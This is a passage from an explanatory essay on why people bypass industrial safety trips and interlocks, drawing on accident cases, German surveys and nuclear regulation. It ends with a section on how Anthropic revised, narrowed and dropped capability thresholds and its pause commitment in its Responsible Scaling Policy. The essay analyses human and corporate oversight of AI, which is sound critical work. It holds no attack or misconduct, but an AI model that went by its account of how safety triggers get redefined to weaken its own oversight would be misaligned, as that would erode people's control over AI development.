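| 100 hours, demands ten times as frequent during the bypass | 1,000 ÷ 9,660 = 10.35% | 10.35% + 0.5% × 89.65% = 10.80% | 9-fold |

In the last row, each bypassed hour counts as ten ordinary ones. The 100 bypassed hours then count as 1,000, and the whole year counts as 8,660 + 1,000 = 9,660. Start-ups can easily be ten times as dangerous as steady running, because temperatures, levels and flows are all changing and the crew may be using equipment that nobody has tried since the last repair.

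A better trip would hardly help. Even one that never failed would cut the risk only 9.7-fold, because the 1,000 demand-hours during the bypass would still be unprotected. Shortening the bypass from 100 hours to 10 would raise the reduction to about 62-fold with the existing trip.

The calculation is even worse for Bayer's temperature interlock, because operators bypassed it at start-up, when a treater is most likely to be cold. If every dangerous situation that requires the interlock occurs while it is bypassed, it does not reduce the risk, however well it works for the rest of the year.

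The CSB has since found more disabled interlocks. In December 2022 it published its findings on a 2018 accident at Kuraray America, in which pressure built up in a reactor and ethylene, a flammable gas, escaped through the emergency relief system (CSB, 2022). Inspectioneering's *CSB Releases Final Report and Incident Animation for the 2018 Ethylene Release* (2022) lists 17 safety issues, including "safety interlock disabling," the design of the relief system's outlet and the presence of nonessential workers during start-up. The list links the disabled interlock to the accident but does not show that a working one would have prevented the release.

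### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

Bayer's operators knew which vessel they were feeding and which interlock they had bypassed. On 23 April 2004 an operator at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, probably mistook the valve he was opening for a jammed one on a tank of dirty water.

The plant made PVC from vinyl chloride, which is highly flammable, in groups of four pressurized reactors. According to the CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), the operator was washing out reactor D306 and next had to drain the water through valves at the bottom. He went to the lower floor and apparently walked up to D310, which stood in the same position in another group. D310 was in the middle of making a batch, at about 70 psi. An interlock kept its bottom valve shut above 10 psi, so the valve did not open.

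Operators could bypass the interlock with an air hose that had quick-connect fittings. Borden Chemical, the previous owner, had installed the hose for emergencies in which operators needed to connect an overheating reactor to an empty one. The operator attached the hose and the valve opened. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped, and the vapor exploded within about five minutes, while other workers were still trying to relieve the pressure. Five people died, including the operator, so the CSB had to reconstruct his actions from the positions of the valves and hoses.

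The CSB (2007) described this as overriding the interlock. "Override" is the better word in the terms used for the storage tank, because the interlock was already holding the valve shut. A working interlock would have looked like a stuck valve to an operator who was sure he was at D306. Both reactors had labels, but the operators on the lower floor did not normally carry radios, and the pressure readings were upstairs.

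The operator did not have permission to use the hose. The procedure required a supervisor to authorize its use, though not to be there, and the shift supervisor said the operator had not asked. Anybody could pick up the hose, and using it left no trace. Formosa had also made it harder to ask for permission. When it bought the plant in 2002, it abolished the group leaders who had run each area and left one shift supervisor in charge of the whole site.

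The defeat was plainly a cause, since the valve would have stayed shut without it. The plant's owners also had repeated chances to prevent it:

- In 1992 a hazard review under Borden recommended a bypass that needed a supervisor's key. Borden never installed one.
- In 1999 another Borden team recognized that somebody could release the contents of a running reactor, with severe consequences, but accepted the interlock, the procedures and training as sufficient.
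- In June 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, went to the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which did not ignite. The Illiopolis managers took no action, on the ground that the Baton Rouge reactors lacked an interlock like theirs.
- In February 2004 an operator at Illiopolis itself used the air hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into another tank. The managers retrained the operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. The staff could not agree on a design, and the explosion came 22 days after the deadline.

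The CSB applied Layer of Protection Analysis, in which engineers count only the safeguards they can rely on to work independently. It judged that the interlock would probably get no credit under this method, because the bypass was easy to use, poorly controlled and untraceable. In the arithmetic above, that means leaving out the trip entirely, not just for the hours when someone is known to have bypassed it.

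A lock on the hose would probably have saved the Illiopolis plant, but locks also depend on how people use them. At Formosa's plant in Delaware City, Delaware, each bottom valve had a chain with two locks. The cleaning operator held one key and the control-room operator held the other, so both had to agree to open the valve. In May 2005 the control-room operator handed over the second key without looking at the reactor. The cleaner went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride.

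### Several protections down at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC) escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people living nearby. Union Carbide also owned the plant in Institute, West Virginia, at the time.

MIC reacts violently with water and can react with itself if it gets too warm. According to the CSB, operators at Institute kept it at or below 0 °C, using a coolant that would not react with MIC if the chiller leaked. Vents carried any escaping gas to treatment equipment. The Bhopal plant had similar protections, but three were out of action when water got into a storage tank. Managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, the scrubber meant to neutralize escaping gas was on standby, and maintenance workers had disconnected the flare meant to burn it.

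These were mostly management decisions about idle equipment and repairs, and no operator had to bypass a protection that night. Suppose each protection would fail one time in ten, independently of the others. All three would then fail together one time in a thousand. With all three out of service, they fail every time, although each decision to shut one down might have looked tolerable by itself.

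Water started the accident, not any of the three idle safety systems. How the water got in is still in dispute: Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while others blamed the washing of nearby pipes. The missing refrigeration probably made the disaster worse, since cold MIC reacts more slowly and the crew would have had longer to act. The idle scrubber and flare probably mattered less. Neither was built for a release of that size, so they might have reduced the cloud but would probably not have stopped it.

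### A missing padlock at Buncefield

The Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, was set up almost exactly like the storage tank described at the start. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 was filling with gasoline. *Buncefield*, the official account by the regulators' Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes a gauge that let employees monitor the level and an independent high-level switch that was meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge stuck, the switch did not stop the filling, and the tank overflowed. The vapor formed a cloud that exploded the next morning.

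The gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service in August 2005, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). The switch was meant as a backup and did not depend on the gauge, so the design met the usual requirement for independent layers. But the switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and without the padlock the switch could not be relied on to detect anything. A technician could therefore test the switch, find that it worked, and leave it disabled.

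Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, traces how the instruction got lost. One company, TAV, made the switch, and another, Motherwell, ordered it and installed the trip system. TAV's design depended on the technician refitting the padlock after every test. The supplier did not explain what the padlock was for, so a person who left it off would have seen no reason to worry. Padlocks usually prevent tampering, so an unlocked lever looks like a security lapse rather than a disabled trip.

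Nobody authorized disabling the trip, because nobody knew they were doing it. In effect, whoever last tested the trip controlled whether it worked. The disabled trip was still a cause of the explosion, since a working switch would have shut off the gasoline after the gauge stuck.

IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes operators who had no confidence in the switch, even though maintenance tests showed that it worked. The depot had run tanks for months without working high-level switches, and had fitted the new type without reviewing the change. The staff had also given up logging the regular faults. The operators were right to doubt the switch, but they kept filling the tanks.

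The courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

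## Why people bypass trips and the rules that restrain them

Whoever left the padlock off the switch at Buncefield probably didn't know it mattered. More often, people knowingly disable a safety device to save time, to see what a machine is doing, or to get past a trip that seems to activate needlessly. A rule that ignores these reasons doesn't remove them, so people look for a way around it.

### What accident reports leave out

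Accident investigators study plants that have had accidents, not those where a technician clipped a wire across a level switch, finished the job and removed the wire without incident. Their reports can show that a bypass helped to cause a particular explosion, but not how risky bypassing is in general. Measuring that risk would require knowing how many hours similar plants ran with and without a protection bypassed, and how many accidents happened in each case.

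The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, points out that no instruction foresees every local circumstance, so people practically never follow instructions to the letter. Civil servants can stage a strike just by following every rule exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a formal rule, often while following the plant's established practice. They would probably find broken rules at a plant without an accident too.

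Germany's industrial accident insurers could not say how many machine accidents involved a defeated safeguard, because their routine statistics had no code for it. They counted 676,690 nonfatal and 385 fatal accidents at machines from 1996 to 2000, about 41 percent of them while somebody was operating or controlling the machine.

### Machine guards in German workshops

HVBG, the federation of these insurers, therefore looked for defeats that had not necessarily led to an accident. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) describe two surveys they began in 2004, mainly in metalworking, in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a report on the defeating of machine safeguards. The typical safeguard was an interlock, a switch on the door of a lathe or milling machine that lets the machine run only while the door is shut. Operators defeated it by plugging in a spare actuator so that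 the switch registered a closed door, by bridging its contacts, or by removing the switch.

In the first survey, 940 people, about 65 percent of them inspectors or company safety specialists, estimated how many safeguards in their firms were out of action. Most filled in the short questionnaire at the insurers' training centers. In the second, inspectors on routine visits completed a long questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard or somebody pointed one out. They recorded 202 cases, and in many of them the operators explained what they had done.

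The estimates in the first survey averaged about 37 percent, which Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide into 14 percent defeated permanently and 23 percent temporarily. The successor federation, DGUV, ran an online survey between 2020 and 2022 and published the results in 2024 as *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*.

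| | Apfeld and colleagues, 2004 | DGUV, 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| People answering | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All |
| Permanently defeated | 14% of safeguards | 10% of machines |
| Temporarily defeated | 23% of safeguards | 17.2% of machines |
| Tolerance by managers | In about a third of firms | 50.7% knew of a case that a superior had been aware of |

The lower figure in the newer survey does not show that defeating safeguards has become rarer, because one survey asked about safeguards and the other about machines, which can each have several safeguards. In the wood and metal industries, the closest match to the first survey, the newer estimate was 39.6 percent of machines. However, 57.3 percent of those who answered thought that defeating safeguards had become less common over ten years, and 18.5 percent thought it had become more common.

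All these figures are estimates by people who care about safety, not counts. Apfeld and colleagues considered a full count but rejected it because the metalworking insurers alone covered some 133,000 firms. Safety specialists inside companies gave lower figures than the group as a whole, though still nearly a third. The true share could be well above or below 37 percent, but that estimate would have to be at least ten times too high for defeating to look rare.

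The 202 cases are better evidence of why people defeat safeguards than of how often they do, because the inspectors chose cases where a safeguard was out of action, and easily visible defeats were probably overrepresented. These machines had 27 accidents and 13 near misses, about one for every five machines. Apfeld and colleagues warn that the defeat was not always the only cause. They also had no comparison group of similar machines with working safeguards, so even this survey cannot be used to estimate how much defeating a safeguard adds to the risk.

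EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated safeguards and cites the newer German survey as its source. None of the survey's 16 published questions asked for a number of injuries, so the figure must come from a further estimate.

### Time, visibility and nuisance trips

When asked why people defeat safeguards, the first group mentioned time or output in 43 percent of their answers. Of the operators in the second survey, 83 percent thought that defeating safeguards also benefited the company, 60 percent said the company tolerated it, and 14 percent said the company expected it of them. An operator who uses a spare actuator to defeat a safeguard and save the company time therefore has little reason to feel they are doing wrong. At the Institute plant, nobody had set a deadline,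 but everybody knew that stocks of methomyl were running down.

People often bypass a safeguard because the job is hard or impossible with it working. A machinist setting up a new part wants to watch the tool cut, but the closed door blocks the view. In the newer survey, 63.3 percent named troubleshooting as a task for which people defeat safeguards, 52.1 percent named setting up and 51.1 percent named repair. Apfeld and colleagues found that 30 to 40 percent of the machines whose safeguards were defeated for automatic running or setting up offered no safe way to do the work with the safeguard on. The machines' age doesn't explain this, since 58 percent dated from 1995 or later. Bayer had the same problem on a larger scale with a heater that could not reach the temperature its own interlock required.

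False trips frustrate people. They are also costly, which is why the RBMK's designers avoided complete shutdowns. The harder problem is that a true trip can look just like a false one. The centrifuge trips at Institute were genuine, but the operators blamed an electrical fault.

Ignorance of what a protection guards against plays a part even when people defeat it knowingly. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger created by the defeats at 4.23, while operators rated it at 2.53. Only 7 percent of the operators felt unsafe at the machine. Apfeld and colleagues treat the experts' rating as close to the truth. That is reasonable, but both groups generalize from what they see, and inspectors hear about the worst accidents while operators mostly have uneventful days.

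### Why uneventful bypasses prove so little

Apfeld and colleagues explain the operators' low ratings partly by habit. Somebody who has defeated a safeguard a thousand times without harm comes to believe that nothing ever happens. They cite the finding that operators who defeated a safeguard for one task left it defeated for automatic running in 69 percent of cases, although about 90 percent of the defeats were quick to undo.

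A long record without accidents is weak evidence that bypassing a trip is safe. Suppose a plant needs a trip to prevent an accident once every ten years of ordinary running, on average, and the crew bypasses it for 100 hours every year. The chance that the trip is needed during one year's bypass is about 1 in 880. After 40 years, there is a 96 percent chance that this has never happened. Even if the trip is ten times as likely to be needed during the bypass, as it may be at start-up, the chance is still 63 percent. An operator can therefore bypass the trip throughout a career without an accident, even though the practice would eventually destroy the plant.

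### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for a related process after studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas got past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. The presidential commission said that managers had broken safety rules under schedule pressure. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she started from that explanation and closely studied the three most controversial apparent violations, but found that the actions had followed NASA's rules.

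In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after severe O-ring damage, and a manager then waived it before each of the remaining flights that year. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra engineering review, but the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore".

Vaughan attributes the failure to a sequence that NASA repeated launch after launch. Engineers found damaged O-rings, treated the damage as a sign of danger, analyzed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight made that decision a precedent. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment", and the process the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers agreed on these assessments until the night before the last launch. Tight budgets made compromise seem normal. Reviews also cut the evidence as it moved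 up, so arguments that lasted a day at the lowest level got two pages and ten minutes at the top.

This fits the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island, which the crew had come to accept, and the sticking gauge at Buncefield, whose faults the staff had stopped logging. It also fits the isolation of Chernobyl's emergency cooling, which was already in the 1984 and 1985 test programs. The Bayer plant at Institute fits less exactly. The bypass became normal there too, but NASA's engineers had at least analyzed the damage they accepted, and there is no sign that anybody at Bayer analyzed the bypass before it became a habit. The crew's decision to cut injection at Three Mile Island does not fit, because they were applying what their instructors had taught them rather than widening an exception to a rule.

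Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance explains accidents better than it predicts them. She found the phrase "acceptable risk" on charts for other shuttle parts throughout the program, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge the risks that remained after they had done everything they could. An organization goes through much the same steps whether the anomaly it accepts turns out to be harmless or fatal.

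### Rasmussen and the drift toward the boundary

Rasmussen tried to explain what moves a whole organization toward unsafe work. He pictured work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from bankruptcy and workers push away from overload, and both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push it back, but only while they continue.

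Layers of protection make this drift hard to notice, because weakening one layer has no immediate visible effect. How far one person can safely drift also depends on what people in other departments have done to the other layers, which that person usually cannot see.

Bhopal fits Rasmussen's account of drift most clearly, since three protections were out of action through separate decisions that each saved money or effort. Texas City and Illiopolis also fit, because both plants had cut the staff who might have noticed trouble. Rasmussen also named Chernobyl, but that case is weaker. The RBMK's designers had put continued running ahead of automatic protection, so the crew inherited much of the danger rather than drifting into it. Three Mile Island hardly fits, because the decision to cut the injection had nothing to do with saving money or effort. Rasmussen drew his examples from accident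 inquiries, so they don't show how often drift stops short of disaster.

Jens Rasmussen doubted that bigger safety margins would solve the problem, because people adapt and use them up. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practice working near it. Chernobyl's operators had no dial for the reactivity margin, so they could neither see the boundary nor practice working near it.

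### Reason's types of violation

The British psychologist James Reason distinguished errors, which are unintended departures from safe practice, from violations, in which people break a rule on purpose. He sorted violations roughly into routine ones, which have become the normal way of working; optimizing ones, which people commit for speed or thrill; necessary or situational ones, where the job cannot be done within the rules; and exceptional ones, which are rare and happen in unusual circumstances.

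| Defeat | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Temperature interlock at Institute | Situational at first, because of the weak heater, then routine |
| Filling the tower past its alarm at Texas City | Routine |
| Air hose at Illiopolis | A violation on top of an error, since the operator probably thought he was at another reactor |
| Drum-level setpoint at Chernobyl | A violation if the crew left it on purpose, and otherwise an error |
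| Turbine trip at Chernobyl | Neither, since the rules provided for the block |
| Cutting the injection at Three Mile Island | An error, made by following training |
| Padlock at Buncefield | An error, made in ignorance |

Only the first three are clearly violations. Thrill-seeking also seems to be rare. Only 3 percent of the German operators saw defeating a safeguard as a sporting challenge. The threat of punishment might have deterred some of the violations, but it could not have helped the crew at Three Mile Island or the technician at Buncefield.

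### When defeating a protection is right

The NRC's staff had to decide whether American reactors were vulnerable to the kind of bypassing that the Soviet delegation had described in Vienna. The resulting 1989 report, *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation*, describes two ordinary kinds of bypass.

A maintenance bypass takes one of several redundant channels out of service for testing or repair. The remaining channels can still perform the safety function, but with less redundancy. An operating bypass blocks a protection that does not suit the plant's present state. For example, low pressure in a reactor running at power suggests a leak and starts the emergency cooling. During a planned shutdown, the crew lowers the pressure on purpose, and the bypass keeps the cooling from starting unnecessarily. The NRC's staff argued that bypasses, used correctly, make a plant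 safer, because false starts disrupt it and make needless demands on its safety systems.

Many American reactor licenses contain a few exceptions that let operators bypass safety systems for infrequent tests. Staff usually run these tests at reduced power with some trips set lower, so that the reactor shuts down sooner if power rises.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows reactor staff to depart from a procedure or even from the license in an emergency. The action must be needed immediately to protect the public, there must be no obvious action within the license that would protect people as well, and at least a licensed senior operator must approve it. Some such clause is hard to do without, because no rulebook covers every emergency, but it depends on the staff having understood the emergency. The crew at Three Mile Island were sure that the injection was endangering the reactor,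 and people with that belief could have invoked the clause in good faith.

The NRC dealt with that mistake by replacing the operator's judgment with a measurement. In April 1979, within days of the accident, it told owners of the same make of reactor when operators could stop high-pressure injection that had started automatically on low pressure. They could stop it once the low-pressure pumps had taken over and the flow had been stable for 20 minutes. Otherwise, they could stop it only after it had run for at least 20 minutes and the water in the main pipes was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point at the existing pressure. If that margin disappeared after they stopped the injection, they had to restart it. They were also not to rely on the pressurizer level alone.

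The crew at Three Mile Island would have failed both tests, because they cut the flow within minutes, when some of the water was already boiling. Operators can follow the rule without finding the leak or knowing why the pressurizer is full. It still allows them to stop the pumps eventually, which is sometimes necessary because cold water at high pressure can damage the reactor vessel.

The NRC then extended the idea to emergency procedures in general. The old procedures gave instructions for each type of accident, so operators first had to work out which type they were facing. The new "symptom-based" procedures start from readings such as temperature and pressure. Ten years after the accident, some plants had still not adopted them, and NRC audits found faults in how several others had done so.

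### Making a bypass end by itself

The simplest control on a forgotten bypass is a circuit that cancels it. IEEE 279, a 1971 American standard for reactor protection, required an operating bypass to end automatically when the plant entered a state where it needed the protection. Its successor, IEEE 603, keeps this requirement but also allows designs that instead shut the reactor down or restore the conditions under which the bypass is permitted. In the shutdown example, the block on emergency cooling would end as the pressure rose at the next start-up.

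Automatic switching counters forgetfulness and the habit of leaving a bypass in place, which accounted for many of the defeated safeguards in German workshops. It would also have tightened Chernobyl's drum-level protection at low power without relying on an overloaded operator, but the designers had ruled it out. It can only reverse bypasses that it controls, though. The Chernobyl crew had isolated the emergency cooling with hand valves, which no circuit could have reopened when the test was postponed.

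### Showing that a protection is off

IEEE 279 also required a continuous indication in the control room whenever part of a safety system was bypassed. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.47 adds that the indication should come on automatically for any bypass that staff expect to use more than once a year while the plant needs the system. The display is meant for people who did not set the bypass, especially the next shift. At Institute, such a display could have shown the operators that the circulation interlock was still bypassed after the programmers had left.

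In practice, plants combined automatic signals with boards and logs that staff updated by hand, and a study for the NRC found that staff were prone to mistakes when updating them. A separate 1986 NRC report examined cases in which staff had worked on the wrong reactor or the wrong one of two duplicate systems, mainly because labels were missing, illegible or unclear. The Illiopolis operator's probable mix-up shows that clear labels are not always enough.

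A display also has to be seen, and the crew at Three Mile Island missed the lights that correctly showed the closed feedwater valves.

### Time limits and substitutes

American licenses also limit how long part of a safety system may be out of service before the staff must shut the reactor down or restrict it to a state where that system isn't needed. The limit directly counters pressure for output, because it settles in advance what happens if the system isn't restored in time. It also does much to keep risk down, since shortening a bypass can reduce risk far more than improving the trip. The approval to isolate Chernobyl's emergency cooling apparently had no such limit.

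The IEC standard for the process industry, which covers chemical plants, allows a process to keep running with a safety device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. On the storage tank, the measure could be a worker who stands by the gauge with a hand on the pump's stop button. With the trip in bypass, the tank overflowed about once in 110 years. A worker who fails one time in ten would lengthen that to about 1,100 years, a tenth of the interval with the trip working. This holds only if the worker uses a different gauge from the controller and is not the same person who failed to respond to the horn.

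### Who has to agree

Independent approval is meant to give the decision to someone who does not benefit from it. American reactor owners may change their plants and run tests without NRC approval, unless the change affects the license's technical specifications or raises an "unreviewed safety question". In 1989 a change raised such a question if it made a known accident more likely or more severe, made a new kind of accident possible, or reduced a safety margin.

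The plant's owner decides whether a change or test needs to go to the NRC first. Owners carried out thousands of these reviews a year, and the NRC's staff thought the system mostly worked, but inspections and audits found some changes that the NRC should have seen beforehand. In some cases the owner had framed the question too narrowly and concluded that it didn't need to ask. The NRC punished some of these violations. It also accepted that it could not review every change in advance, so the people who wanted a test would usually be the first to judge whether outsiders should see it.

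Approval can also become a formality. NASA required a review and a signature for every waiver, and it obtained both before every launch. A limit on consecutive waivers would have been a stronger restraint, because NASA would eventually have had to fix the boosters or stop flying.

### Two keys and several witnesses

After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities told INSAG that they had made it impossible to bypass the emergency protection while an RBMK was at power. The 1992 IAEA report lists two measures: an operating limit that forbids the bypass, and a system that requires two keys to carry it out. INSAG wrote only that it "has been told" of these changes and offered no evidence of how they worked in practice.

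Requiring two keys should stop someone from acting alone in haste or by mistake. It would have been a great improvement on the jumper wires at Chernobyl's Unit 4, which anybody at the panel could connect. But two people can share a mistaken belief. Five operators went along with stopping the injection at Davis-Besse, and at Delaware City the second keyholder just handed over the key. Ten percent of the German operators reported strong pressure from colleagues to defeat safeguards, and a second key is not much of an obstacle under that kind of pressure.

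The NRC's staff made a similar argument about American control rooms. Several people are always on duty, so an operator who wanted to bypass a required system "without just cause" would need their agreement. Many designs also have interlocks that prevent plant staff from bypassing two duplicate channels at once, and in some designs the attempt triggers the protection. The NRC's staff concluded that deliberate bypassing of a safety function was very unlikely, though they listed many ways to do it, including installing jumper wires, pulling fuses, blocking relays and closing a valve by hand. They thought bypassing was generally harder at newer plants, which had better circuits and procedures.

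Their conclusion rested on judgment, without figures to back it up. The same review recommended research on how often and how seriously American staff broke procedures, because nobody had a firm basis for reassurance. It also relied on the 1986 charges about bypasses at Chernobyl, most of which INSAG later withdrew. Its section on bypassing left out systems that people disable unintentionally, so it would not cover the padlock at Buncefield and perhaps not the closed valves at Three Mile Island.

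### Bosses and better machines

Some evidence suggests that managers' attitudes matter. In the newer German survey, safeguards were out of action on 33 percent of machines in companies where managers tolerated defeating, against 22.9 percent where they did not. Accidents caused by defeating were about twice as common where managers tolerated it, at 36.8 percent against 17.9 percent. Accidents may explain part of this link, because the survey measured tolerance by whether a superior had known of a defeat, and a superior can learn of one from an accident.

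When DGUV asked what would help most, 72.4 percent of respondents chose more intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine. A clear commitment by management came second at 66.9 percent, while 48.8 percent chose tougher action against offenders. In the earlier survey, some operators wanted a better view of the work, and others wanted an extra operating mode for jobs that the existing modes made impossible.

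That removes the reason for the bypass, which the locks, displays and signatures cannot do. It has to start early, because if a machine cannot be set up with its door shut, operators will be tempted to defeat the safeguard for as long as the firm owns it. In the newer survey, 65.2 percent of large companies considered the risk of defeating when they bought machines, but only 34 percent of companies with fewer than 50 employees did. More than a fifth of respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard while installing or servicing a machine, and some reported that the machine had arrived with the spare actuator.

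## How AI developers have changed, delayed and disputed their pause triggers

An AI developer can change its own limit by publishing a new version of a document, whereas a lathe operator who wants to get past the door switch has to tamper with the machine. The developer also runs its own tests and decides what the results mean.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a long public record of changes to its pause triggers. In September 2023 it published the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework, which is a policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. By July 2026 the RSP had reached version 3.4, and Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI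 that automates AI research. That threshold is the one most directly relevant to a pause, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on the other dangers faster than a company can test for them.

### What a threshold needs in order to work

A capability threshold can stop work only if somebody has defined the ability, devised a test for it, named a person to judge the result and decided what happens next. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 defined its AI R&D-4 threshold as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

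Anthropic ran its full tests on any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if it had four times the effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts gains in efficiency, or six months' worth of improvements made after the main training. The company then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had reached it, which made the rule fail-safe. For automated research, Anthropic also allowed itself a shortcut, treating the threshold as out of reach if a model could not yet handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

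A model past AI R&D-4 would have needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic would also have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

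Anthropic has some checks. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgments were right. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside review of a risk assessment. It had not used that power by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

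### The automated-research threshold, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this to a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing but no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for automated research, which the 2023 policy had lacked.

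| Version | What would cross the threshold | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Such AI could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | To make clear which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
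| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, as distinct from doubling researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording could mean either |

After the split in March 2025, a model that could replace a junior researcher would need ASL-3 security, and one that could dramatically speed up progress would need at least ASL-4, which is meant to stop theft by states.

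On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the nearer of these two thresholds, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed AI R&D-4. Williams and Freund point out that the remaining test, two years of progress in one year, was how Anthropic had previously measured AI R&D-5. The company had therefore dropped the threshold that its models were approaching and kept the more distant one.

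The announcement of version 3.0 explained the rewrite but not this step. The step may have been defensible, because Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed a threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 that same day in February. A report required for every such model is harder to avoid than one that depends on a doubtful judgment. But Anthropic also conceded in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, and AI R&D-4 had been an earlier threshold.

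Anthropic wrote that the April clarification did not significantly change the substance, but it did settle the question in favor of the more demanding reading. If, for illustration, half of AI progress comes from research work and half from growth in computing power, then AI that makes researchers twice as productive would speed up progress by only a factor of 1.5. That would cross a threshold based on productivity but fall well short of one based on capabilities.

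By version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, the definition had grown considerably. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), describes two ways to meet it. One was a model able to replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive price, and the other was a doubling of the pace of progress that the company observed or expected. Anthropic had to compare the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without such help. Automation also had to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend had to look likely to accelerate further if it continued. Each condition has a sensible purpose, since a company can double its pace just by buying more computers, but each also gives the people who apply the definition another point to dispute.

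Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered two rewritten thresholds, one of them for novel chemical and biological weapons, The Next Web reports. That threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" a capable group make such weapons, and now applied to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic made the change in May and said it was meant to more closely track the danger the company was worried about. The August report concluded that Anthropic's models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, that finding would have made it hard to argue that the threshold had not been reached. "Significantly help" was vague, but replacing it moved the limit just as the models were approaching it.

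### Dropping the commitment to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready, but version 3.0 of the framework dropped the commitment.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by a single careful company could leave the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If the others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models or influence the rest. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

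The argument holds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add. Anthropic is badly placed to judge whether it does, and any developer that trusts its own intentions can make the same argument. If they all do, nobody pauses, even when they would all prefer a general pause to a general race.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. The thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the protections it had envisaged were beyond any single company. The research institute RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have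 kept its promises on paper by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

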